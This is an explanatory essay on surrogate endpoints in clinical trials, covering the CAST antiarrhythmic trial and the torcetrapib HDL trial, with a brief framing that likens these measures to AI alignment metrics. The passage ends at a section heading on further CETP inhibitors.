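# Surrogate endpoints in medicine and what they imply for alignment metrics

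## What a surrogate endpoint is and why trials use one

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial of a blood pressure drug can compare blood pressure after eight weeks instead of counting strokes over five years. This substitution saves time and money, and a large share of modern drug approvals depend on it. But it is risky because a drug can improve the measurement and leave patients no better off, or worse off. Since the late 1980s, doctors, statisticians and regulators have learned a lot about when the substitution works and when it fails.

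People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, are in a somewhat similar position. They want to know how future, more capable systems will behave once people rely on them, but they can only measure how today's models score on tests. Medical researchers have used substitute measures for much longer, and they have often gone back later to count how many patients died.

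### Trials and their endpoints

The standard test of a drug is the randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit patients with the same condition and randomly assign each one to a treatment arm, which gets the drug, or a control arm, which gets a placebo or the existing treatment. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is in which arm.

Trials assign patients at random because doctors might otherwise give the drug to their sicker patients, or their fitter ones, and a later difference in deaths could simply reflect that choice. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, even in traits nobody recorded. Statisticians can calculate how large a gap in deaths chance alone tends to produce, and a much larger gap is evidence that the drug caused it.

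Before a trial starts, the researchers have to say what they will compare. The usual American definitions come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The *BEST Resource* describes an endpoint as a precisely defined variable that researchers analyse statistically to answer a particular question. Researchers make the variable precise by specifying what they will assess, when, and with what tool. "Death from any cause within twelve months of enrolment" is precise enough to be an endpoint, but "heart health" is too vague.

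A clinical outcome describes or reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". Examples include death, stroke, pain and the ability to climb stairs. A clinical endpoint measures such an outcome directly. A marker, or biomarker, is a defined characteristic that researchers measure as an indicator of normal biology, disease or the response to a treatment. Cholesterol level is a biomarker, and people cannot feel it. The working group states that a biomarker does not measure how anyone feels, functions or survives.

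A surrogate endpoint is "a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions, or survives". Researchers use it because they expect it to predict clinical benefit or harm, based on evidence from biology, population studies or earlier trials.

Most surrogates are markers, but some measures are hard to classify. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group treats exercise tolerance in heart failure as an "intermediate clinical endpoint", because being able to exercise is itself a way of functioning. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a policy paper from an American institute that assesses the value of drugs, classes the distance a patient can walk in six minutes as a surrogate. Both classifications are defensible, because walking distance matters to the patient and the trial also uses it in place of an outcome that matters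 more.

Trials that count deaths or heart attacks usually report their result as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which patients who have not yet had the event go on to have it. The hazard ratio is that rate in the treatment arm divided by the rate in the control arm, so 1 means no difference, below 1 means fewer events under treatment, and above 1 means more. If 4 percent of control patients and 3 percent of treated patients die within a year, the hazard ratio is about 0.75. It is also about 0.75 if treatment lowers deaths from 40 percent to about 32 percent, a far larger benefit, so readers need the underlying rates as well as the ratio. Trials also report a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of hazard ratios that fit the data. If that range includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that the drug makes no difference.

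### How much evidence stands behind a surrogate

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group sorts surrogates by how well researchers have established their link to the clinical endpoint. The lowest level is the candidate surrogate, whose ability to predict benefit is still under evaluation.

The next level up is a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The mechanism of the disease or population studies provide strong evidence for it, but there is too little trial data to confirm it. One example is the reduction of amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain, in Alzheimer's disease. The FDA can use such a surrogate to approve a drug for a serious condition through a separate route called accelerated approval, which normally requires the company to run a further trial. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 approvals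 through the end of June 2025.

A surrogate is validated when a clear mechanism and strong clinical data both indicate that a treatment's effect on it predicts a specific clinical benefit. A company can win ordinary approval for a treatment based on its effect on a validated surrogate, without a separate study of the benefit.

The wording of that top grade is demanding. As Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out, a surrogate has to predict how the clinical endpoint changes *after treatment*, so a correlation between the marker and the illness is not enough. Many markers predict who will fall ill or die sooner, but researchers have to intervene to check whether a marker also predicts the effect of treatment.

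"Validated" can also mean something weaker, that a laboratory has shown a test to be accurate and precise. A blood test can pass this analytical validation and still measure something unrelated to whether a drug helps.

### The arithmetic of a smaller trial

Suppose 4 percent of patients with a heart condition die within a year on existing treatment, and a new drug would cut this to 3 percent. The drug would prevent one death in four, a benefit most cardiologists would welcome. How many patients would a trial need to detect that difference?

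The answer depends on two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference when the drug does nothing (the significance level), and they want an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (the power).

The death rate in each arm wobbles by chance, and so does the difference between the arms. The typical size of that wobble is the standard error. With *n* patients per arm and true death rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is the square root of [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*. To be significant at the 5 percent level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar in 80 percent of trials, the true difference has to lie a further 0.842 standard errors beyond it, or 2.802 in all. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.802 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

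*n* per arm = 2.802² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The square of 2.802 is 7.85, the bracket is 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0675, and the denominator is 0.01² = 0.0001. So *n* is 7.85 × 0.0675 / 0.0001, or about 5,300 patients per arm. The researchers must enrol about 10,600 people and follow each of them until death or the end of the trial.

Now suppose that the same drug shifts a marker by half a standard deviation, the standard deviation (σ) being the usual measure of how much the marker varies from patient to patient. If systolic blood pressure had a standard deviation of 16 points among these patients, the shift would be 8 points. The standard error of a difference between two averages is the square root of 2σ² / *n*, and for a shift of size δ the same reasoning gives:

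*n* per arm = 2 × 2.802² × σ² / δ²

When δ is half of σ, this is 2 × 7.85 / 0.25, or 62.8, so the trial needs 63 patients per arm. If the marker responds quickly, the trial takes a few weeks.

The first trial needs about 84 times as many patients because nearly everyone survives in both arms, so most patients contribute very little information about the difference. A one-percentage-point fall in the death rate is a shift of only about 0.054 standard deviations. The marker's shift of 0.5 standard deviations is about nine times as large, and the required number of patients falls with the square of the shift.

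These inputs favour the marker, and others would narrow the gap. If a drug moved the marker by only a quarter of a standard deviation, the trial would need about 250 patients per arm. If half the patients with a disease die within a year, a trial could detect a fall in one-year mortality from 50 to 40 percent with about 385 per arm. Surrogates reduce the number of patients needed most when the clinical event is rare, and shorten trials most when the event takes a long time to occur.

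A surrogate endpoint can make a trial shorter and smaller. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* also mentions using one when a trial on the clinical endpoint would be unethical.

The formulas don't account for how poorly a small trial detects harms. Kaltenboeck and colleagues observe that a surrogate predicts a treatment's benefit and does not measure its risks. Researchers have to detect harms some other way, and 126 patients give them little chance of doing so. If the drug unexpectedly *raised* deaths from 3 to 4 percent, a trial with 63 patients per arm would have about two deaths in one arm and two or three in the other, on average. The chance of a significant result on deaths would be around 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent for a drug that did nothing.

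### What regulators accept, and how often

Congress requires the FDA to publish a list of the surrogates it accepts. The list, called the *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, has well over a hundred entries. Three of the best known support ordinary approval: blood pressure for hypertension drugs, LDL ("bad") cholesterol for lipid-lowering drugs, and viral load (the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood) for antiviral drugs.

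Blood pressure is perhaps the easiest example to follow. Many trials, using a range of drugs, have shown that lowering systolic pressure lowers the risk of stroke, so the FDA accepts lower blood pressure as a surrogate for lower stroke risk. The table reflects the variety of drugs tested. For hypertension, the agency accepts blood pressure whatever the drug's mechanism, while it accepts LDL cholesterol only for lipid-lowering drugs and viral load only for antivirals.

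The FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint only for a particular use, and decides case by case based on the disease, the patients, the drug's mechanism and the other treatments available. For example, a company may use bone density to show that an osteoporosis drug works in men, but only after showing that the drug reduces new spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. One reason for this caution is that fluoride treatment raised bone density in patients with osteoporosis, but fractures also increased. The review *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* includes this among several such failures.

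The latest count of how often drugs are approved on surrogate endpoints covers only cancer drugs for adults. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 such approvals from 2006 to 2025. In the last five of those years, 42.6 percent were based on response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Another 32.9 percent were based on progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. Only 18.7 percent were based on overall survival, down from 40 percent in 2006–2010. More than a third of the recent approvals came from single-arm trials, which have no randomised control group.

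The figures for all types of drugs are older and not entirely consistent. The share of approvals that used surrogates rose from 48 percent in 1995–1997 to 60 percent in 2015–2017, according to AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?*. The FDA's figure is 45 percent of new drugs for 2010–2012. CenterWatch's *Surrogate Endpoints, Fewer Trials Continue to Back Novel Drug Approvals* summarised an analysis of the 75 pivotal trials (those on which an approval rests) for the new drugs of 2020. Of these trials, 34 (45 percent) had a surrogate as the primary endpoint. Some of these figures count drugs and others count trials, so it would be rash to read a trend into them. Surrogates seem to support roughly half of all new drug approvals and about three quarters of recent cancer approvals.

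The trials are often small, too. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Agents in 2024*, by Sanchez, Wright and Agboola, reports a median of 193 participants for the 54 drugs that the FDA approved that year. Surrogates are probably not the only reason, since 61 percent of those drugs had a rare-disease designation, and patients with rare diseases are hard to find. Still, 193 is far closer to the result of the second calculation above than to that of the first.

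The slower measurement does not always follow later. Pharmacy Times' *Frequent use of surrogate markers could create uncertainty for breakthrough designated drugs* covered approvals from 2013 to 2023 of drugs with "breakthrough" status, which the FDA gives to treatments that look like a large improvement early on. Of the 105 that went through the ordinary route, 61 rested on surrogates alone, and the agency required a later study to confirm efficacy for only 4 of those 61. Skipping that study is appropriate when the surrogate has been validated, since validation is meant to make it unnecessary, but when the surrogate is weaker, nobody may ever find out whether the drug improves the outcome that matters to patients.

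A company could run 84 trials on the marker with the number of patients needed for one mortality trial. Before the mortality trial reported, it could compare doses, drop the compounds that do nothing, and repeatedly improve the rest. It would learn what moves the marker. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased the risk of sudden death. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* also includes this case. Another 84 trials on the heartbeats would only have confirmed the suppression more precisely. Doctors, and anyone else who relies on a faster substitute measurement, need to know when it provides information about the outcome.

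## Antiarrhythmic drugs after a heart attack: the CAST trial

A heart attack scars the heart muscle, and the scar disturbs the electrical signals that keep the heart in rhythm. Many survivors have extra ventricular beats, in which the heart's main pumping chambers contract too early. Most of these patients notice little or nothing. Doctors worried about the extra beats because patients who had them seemed more likely to develop ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers instead of pumping. Ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes unless a shock restores the heart's rhythm.

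### The reasoning, and what doctors prescribed

Doctors concluded from two observations that antiarrhythmic drugs should prevent sudden deaths. First, patients with more frequent extra beats were more likely to die. Maloney (1989) noted in an editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, that this held independently of the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Second, portable heart monitors showed that several drugs suppressed the extra beats.

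Both observations were sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The extra beats might be a sign of badly damaged heart muscle, and that damage might cause the deaths. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a description of the trial by its sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an older class of heart drug called beta blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack, but nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias.

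Hospitals had been monitoring and treating extra beats since the late 1960s. Companies developing newer drugs needed to know what evidence the FDA would require. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, takes as given the philosopher Bennett Holman's reconstruction of how this was settled. The FDA and the companies organised a conference on whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats instead. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the expert panel, had company support and, by Holman's account, cut off critical discussion. The FDA accepted suppression of the beats as an endpoint, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a therapeutic effect.

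Encainide and flecainide went on sale in the United States in the mid-1980s. Their labels covered life-threatening arrhythmias and milder ones that caused symptoms, but Maloney reports that doctors also used them widely for benign extra beats. About 200,000 people were taking one or the other by April 1989, according to an FDA estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*. Officials believed most of them had arrhythmias that were not life-threatening. In a survey of American cardiologists before the trial's results came out, about half of the 252 who replied were giving antiarrhythmic drugs to patients like those in the trial, though beta blockers were the most common first choice.

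Bernard Lown, who himself promoted the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed to have them suppressed. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* recounts that a systematic review in 1983 found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. Still, when the institute proposed a placebo-controlled trial, some prominent cardiologists were aghast at the idea of withholding an established treatment, according to *Assumptions and the CAST Trial*, a later recollection by the hospital group CHI Health. To a doctor who already believes that a drug saves lives, giving half the patients a placebo looks like letting some of them die.

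### A trial made up of successes

In 1982 the institute began a pilot study that gave 500 patients one of four drugs or a placebo. The study showed that researchers could find suitable patients and suppress their extra beats. With an average of 100 patients per arm, it was far too small to show whether the drugs affected survival.

The full trial began enrolling in 1987. It took people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, who had at least six extra beats an hour, and whose arrhythmia caused mild symptoms or none. The investigators originally planned to randomise 4,400 patients, enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in sudden deaths. The planned test was one-tailed, designed to detect only a benefit.

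Before randomisation, each patient went through an open-label phase, in which both patient and doctor knew which drug the patient was taking. Doctors tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked the heart monitor. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75 percent). Those 1,727 went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned each of them to the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. Patients whose arrhythmia got worse, or who couldn't tolerate the drugs, did not go on. Patients with only partial suppression went into a separate substudy (Epstein, Bigger and colleagues, 1991, *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*).

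So the drugs had already suppressed the marker, extra heartbeats, in every patient in the main comparison. This made the test about as favourable to the drugs as possible, because it excluded patients whose extra beats they had failed to suppress. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, the benefit should have appeared in this comparison.

### The deaths

The trial's independent safety board reviewed the interim data on 11 April 1989, and within two weeks the investigators were taking patients off encainide and flecainide. J. Thomas Bigger, who chaired the trial's steering committee, told reporters he was "truly stunned and shocked". The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests totaled 33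 on the drugs and 9 on placebo, a relative risk of 3.6.

The final analysis appeared in 1991. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months of follow-up, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 | 2.6 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 | 3.3 |
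| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 | 2.4 |

The overall risk of death was 63/755, or 8.3 percent, on the drugs and 26/743, or 3.5 percent, on placebo. The risk ratio is therefore about 2.4, and the excess is 4.8 percentage points, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from one in 14 to one in 40. Because these patients mostly felt fine, even one additional death in 40 is a very bad result.

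The ratio for arrhythmic deaths was lower than the preliminary 3.6, which also counted survivors of cardiac arrest and was based on only nine events in the placebo group. But the drugs still increased arrhythmic deaths, which they were meant to prevent.

A doctor watching for early warnings would have seen very little. Fainting, angina, heart failure, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal episodes of dangerous rhythm were about equally common in the two groups. Pratt and Moye (1990) point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that company databases on the two drugs already covered more than 3,000 patients and had shown no sign of the danger. Sudden death is common enough after a heart attack that a doctor has no particular reason to blame the drug for any one case. Detecting a rise in the death rate from 3.5 to 8.3 percent takes a control group and, by the formula for comparing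 two death rates, about 370 patients per arm.

Pratt and Moye also found that the placebo group had unusually few arrhythmic deaths, about as few as patients in earlier trials who had no ventricular arrhythmia. A better explanation than luck is that the open-label phase had selected patients with a good outlook for both arms. There were 43 arrhythmic deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials, so a lucky placebo group is a poor explanation for the drugs' apparent danger.

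### How the drugs may have killed

Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels, the pores through which an electrical impulse spreads from one heart cell to the next. They make cells harder to excite, which suppresses extra beats, and they slow the impulse. In healthy muscle, an impulse passes through once and dies out, because every cell it could return to has just fired and can't fire again yet. In and around a scar, or in muscle short of blood, the impulse already travels slowly. If a drug slows it further, the cells where it started may recover before it returns, allowing it to circle repeatedly, which can turn into a fast, lethal rhythm. Counting extra beats would not reveal this danger, because the same slowing also reduces the count.

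The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive but indirect. Maloney suggested in 1989 that the drugs might make fibrillation easier to trigger while the heart was short of blood. Pratt and Moye observed that the excess arrhythmic deaths occurred throughout the trial, which fits a drug that is harmless until the next shortage of blood better than it fits a reaction to starting treatment. The other cardiac deaths also suggest harm when the heart was short of blood. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, against three on placebo, although non-fatal heart attacks were equally common in the two groups. The drugs may have made new heart attacks deadlier without making them more frequent.

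These numbers are small, and the drugs may instead have caused the shock deaths by weakening the heart's pumping. The final report concluded that the mechanism was unknown. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a recent review, attributes the excess deaths to scarring and a continuing shortage of blood to the heart muscle. It notes that only 19 percent of the trial's patients had had a blocked artery reopened by catheter and another 19 percent had had bypass surgery. Slowed conduction in damaged muscle is probably the best explanation, but CAST did not test it directly.

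The FDA restricted both drugs to life-threatening arrhythmias in 1989, and guidelines later extended the warning to almost any structural heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects to this extension because CAST enrolled only people who had had heart attacks, and there are no comparable data for most of the other conditions. The objection is fair, but the lack of data doesn't show that the drugs are safe for people with those conditions either.

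### Moricizine and the first two weeks

The interim data showed no significant excess of deaths on moricizine, so the trial continued with that drug alone, as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the protocol was changed to enrol patients at higher risk, who had more to gain. Patients now had to be 4 to 90 days past their heart attack and have an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less. Doctors could also use a higher dose.

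CAST-II also extended blinded, controlled comparison to the first 14 days of treatment, which turned out to be a more important change. In the first trial, everyone had taken an active drug during the open-label phase, so there was no control group to compare deaths with. In the first two weeks of CAST-II, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing, a risk ratio of about 5.6.

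In the long-term phase, there were 49 deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40), according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). The investigators stopped the trial ahead of schedule in 1991 because of the early deaths and because they calculated a less than 8 percent chance of finding a survival benefit if they continued.

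If CAST-II had kept the old design, moricizine would have looked useless but not clearly harmful, because the patients it harmed most quickly would have died before the comparison began. For the same reason, the figures for encainide and flecainide may understate the harm in ordinary practice, where patients started the drugs without a trial's screening first.

### Why responders did well

Thousands of doctors had prescribed these drugs and watched their patients, and they knew the drugs could make an arrhythmia worse. In a survey of university cardiologists, *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985), 98 percent of the 65 who replied had seen this happen. Doctors could stop the drug in those patients and continue it in the ones who responded, and the responders tended to live longer.

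The CAST investigators later worked out why this was misleading. They compared 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group had 0.59 times the risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest. Patients in that group were older, but fewer of them had a history of heart failure or an earlier heart attack, and their hearts pumped better on average. After the investigators adjusted for such differences, the ratio was still 0.66. A good response to the drug was a sign of a healthier heart, including in ways they hadn't measured. Some of them called this the "healthy responder" phenomenon.

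Suppose a drug multiplies everyone's risk of arrhythmic death by the same amount, and responders who stay on it die at the trial's rate of 5.7 percent. If responders have 0.59 times the risk of non-responders, non-responders on the same drug die at a rate of about 9.7 percent. A doctor can't learn the drug's effect by comparing these two groups, because the effect multiplies both rates and cancels out. The doctor would see only that patients with successful suppression had a 40 percent lower risk, and could easily credit the suppression. To measure the drug's effect, the doctor needs the death rate among responders who *don't* take it, which was 2.2 percent in CAST. Only the placebo group could provide this rate, and some cardiologists had thought it wrong to leave those patients untreated.

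In CAST, more frequent extra beats were associated with a higher risk of death among patients on the drugs but not among those on placebo. This doesn't refute the earlier studies, since everyone in CAST had at least six extra beats an hour and few placebo patients died, which makes a relationship hard to detect. But in the patients whom doctors were most confident about treating, the frequency of extra beats may have been a poor predictor of death even without treatment.

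### How many people died

CAST measured the harm per patient but couldn't measure the number of deaths across the country, and published estimates of that number vary widely. Thomas Moore claimed in *Deadly Medicine* that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more than 50,000 people in two years while the trial was enrolling. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States at the peak, more than all the Americans killed in action in the Vietnam War.

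Excess mortality of 4.8 percentage points over ten months is roughly 5.8 points a year. If all 200,000 users of encainide and flecainide had run that risk, the two drugs would have caused about 11,600 deaths a year. Estimates of several tens of thousands require the further assumption that older antiarrhythmic drugs, which had many more users but which CAST did not test, were about as dangerous.

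Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked for the deaths in national statistics. They fitted a straight line to coronary death rates from 1982 to 1991 and found that the rate did not rise above the line when sales of the new drugs rose. The rate fell from 126 per 100,000 in 1985 to 114 in 1987 and 110 in 1988, when sales peaked, and then to 103 in 1990. They concluded that the data ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

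Their method assumes that the rate would have fallen in a straight line without the drugs. If other treatments improved faster in those years, that could have hidden some of the deaths the drugs caused. The method also could not detect steady harm from the older drugs, because deaths occurring at a similar rate all decade would already be part of the line. Some of the authors were also close to the events. Pratt, for instance, chaired the FDA advisory committee that voted in October 1989 to narrow the labels of two related drugs, according to the Pink Sheet's *LILLY DECABID AND KNOLL RYTHMOL USE SHOULD BE LIMITED TO LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS*.

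For encainide and flecainide alone, the two approaches are easier to reconcile than the headline claims suggest. Many of the 200,000 users had probably never had a heart attack, and their risk may have been much lower than that of CAST's patients. If half of the 200,000 had the excess risk seen in the trial and the rest had none, the estimate falls to about 5,800 deaths a year, just below the range that Anderson and colleagues ruled out.

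## Raising HDL cholesterol: torcetrapib and its successors

Torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug that Pfizer tested in the 2000s, raised HDL cholesterol and lowered LDL cholesterol, as doctors wanted, but more patients died with it than without it. The evidence for HDL was mostly that it predicted who would fall ill, but LDL was among the best-validated surrogates in medicine. A poor choice of marker is therefore a less convincing explanation here than for the deaths in CAST, where nobody had validated the marker that the antiarrhythmic drugs suppressed.

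### HDL, LDL and the protein between them

Cholesterol doesn't dissolve in blood, so the body packs it into particles of fat and protein called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol to the tissues, but some of these particles lodge in artery walls and build up plaque. If a plaque ruptures, a clot can form on it and cause a heart attack or stroke. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles collect cholesterol, including some from artery walls, and help return it to the liver for disposal.

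People with more HDL cholesterol have less coronary heart disease. Rader (2007) notes in *Illuminating HDL*, an editorial on the torcetrapib trial, that raising HDL had been a goal of treatment since researchers first saw this association. The association fits the idea that HDL removes cholesterol from the arteries. But people with low HDL are also more likely to smoke, be overweight or have diabetes, and any of these could be causing the heart disease.

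Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into LDL and similar particles. A drug that blocks CETP therefore leaves more cholesterol in HDL and less in LDL. The idea for such a drug arose because people in Japan who had inherited a lack of CETP had extremely high HDL. The review *Obicetrapib* reports that they also had less coronary disease. The Copenhagen City Heart Study later linked two common gene variants that weaken CETP to fewer cardiovascular events and deaths. According to another review, *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, blocking CETP also prevented plaque in rabbits. In early human studies, torcetrapib raised HDL by 60 to 100 percent and lowered LDL by up to 20 percent.

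The case for raising HDL was stronger than the case for suppressing extra heartbeats, because it drew on population studies, genetics, animal experiments and a known mechanism.

### The ILLUMINATE trial

Pfizer's ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. Doctors first gave patients atorvastatin, a standard statin, as needed to bring their LDL below 100 mg/dL. The investigators then randomly assigned 7,533 patients to add torcetrapib and 7,534 to add a placebo, and planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years.

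Pfizer stopped the trial on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. The day before, the safety board had counted 82 deaths in the torcetrapib arm and 51 in the control arm, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006).

Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, report that both markers had improved after a year on the drug, with HDL up 72.1 percent and LDL down 24.9 percent. Yet the hazard ratio was 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and 1.58 for death from any cause (1.14 to 2.19). Of the patients on torcetrapib, 6.2 percent had a major event and 1.2 percent died, compared with 5.0 percent and 0.8 percent of controls. That is about one extra event for every 83 patients treated and one extra death for every 250.

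According to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events*, the final analysis attributed 49 deaths on torcetrapib and 35 in the control arm to cardiovascular causes. Other causes accounted for 40 deaths on torcetrapib and 20 in the control arm. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the first about one time in six, but one as wide as the second only about one time in 70. The evidence of excess deaths is therefore stronger for non-cardiovascular causes, which a heart drug seems less likely to affect. Rader lists the main ones as cancer, with 24 deaths on torcetrapib against 14, and infection, with 9 against none. The case for cardiovascular harm rests on the much larger count of all major cardiovascular events.

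No marker trial would have detected this rise in deaths. By the formula for comparing two death rates, a trial needs about 9,700 patients per arm, more than even ILLUMINATE had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

### What the artery scans showed

While ILLUMINATE ran, other researchers measured plaque directly in a trial called ILLUSTRATE. They threaded an ultrasound probe into the coronary arteries of patients taking atorvastatin, with or without torcetrapib, and repeated the scan after two years in 910 of them. Nissen and colleagues (2007) reported that torcetrapib raised HDL by about 61 percent and lowered LDL by about 20 percent relative to atorvastatin alone. The share of artery volume taken up by plaque grew by 0.12 percentage points with torcetrapib and 0.19 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

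Two trials of the carotid arteries in the neck gave similar results. The review *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes the first, RADIANCE 1, in 900 people with inherited high cholesterol. Their artery walls, averaged over 12 sites, were no thinner with torcetrapib than without it. At one site, a secondary measure, the walls thickened more with torcetrapib.

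A plaque scan is also a surrogate, though it measures something causally closer to a heart attack than a blood test does. In this case it was a better guide than cholesterol because it correctly suggested that patients were getting no benefit, but it gave little indication that more of them would die.

### A side effect, or the mechanism itself?

Torcetrapib might have harmed patients through an off-target effect, one that did not involve CETP, or blocking CETP might itself be dangerous. The distinction mattered a great deal to companies developing other CETP inhibitors.

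There was good evidence that torcetrapib had an off-target effect. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mmHg on torcetrapib, compared with 0.9 mmHg in the control arm. Potassium fell, while sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone rose. Aldosterone, an adrenal hormone, makes the kidneys retain sodium and shed potassium, a process that doesn't involve CETP, so a drug that raises aldosterone could produce the whole pattern. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, an essay on whether HDL protects the heart, points out that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which don't make CETP.

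It is less clear that the off-target effect caused the deaths. The investigators split the torcetrapib patients by how much their potassium had fallen, and 1.5 percent of those with a larger fall had died, against 1.0 percent of the rest. Splitting them by change in bicarbonate gave 1.5 and 0.9 percent. But patients whose blood pressure rose more had fewer deaths than the rest (0.9 against 1.5 percent). All three splits compare treated patients with one another, and the same kind of comparison misled doctors before CAST about the patients who responded well. For instance, a patient whose potassium drops sharply may already be taking a diuretic for a weak heart.

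The rise in blood pressure also looks too small to explain the additional cardiovascular events in ILLUMINATE. Ettehad and colleagues (2016) pooled trials of blood pressure drugs and found about 20 percent fewer major cardiovascular events for each 10-point fall. On that basis, a net rise of 4.5 points would produce about 11 percent more events, less than half of the increase in ILLUMINATE. Aldosterone may account for some of the remainder, since it also inflames and stiffens blood vessels. *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib* (Barter, Rye and colleagues, 2012) found harm only among patients taking the lowest dose of atorvastatin, 10 mg. Neither explanation fits this finding well, but it could be a chance result of the subgroup analysis.

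One argument against CETP inhibition itself is that it might block the main route by which HDL cholesterol returns to the liver. In humans, that route probably runs through CETP, which transfers the cholesterol to LDL-type particles that the liver then takes up. Rader cites a small study in which torcetrapib slowed HDL turnover but did not increase the amount of cholesterol products that patients excreted. A blood test measures how much cholesterol HDL is holding at that moment, which can rise because less is leaving. HDL also helps the immune system, and CETP inhibitors change its size and composition, which might explain the infections. Rader called the immune explanation a question for research, and he thought the off-target effects had probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths.

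*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that a side effect can't be the whole explanation. It estimates that the LDL change should have cut deaths by 25 percent and the HDL change should have cut them by 75 percent, so a side effect would have to raise deaths by about 125 percent to turn those reductions into a 25 percent increase. This calculation adds percentages that should be multiplied, and it assumes that raising HDL saves lives. If raising HDL does nothing, a side effect would have much less benefit to cancel out. The argument is therefore stronger evidence against a benefit from raising HDL than against a side effect.

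Barter and colleagues concluded in 2007 that they could not rule out harm from CETP inhibition. Determining whether the harm came from CETP inhibition or from torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone required testing a CETP inhibitor that didn't raise aldosterone.

### Four more CETP inhibitors

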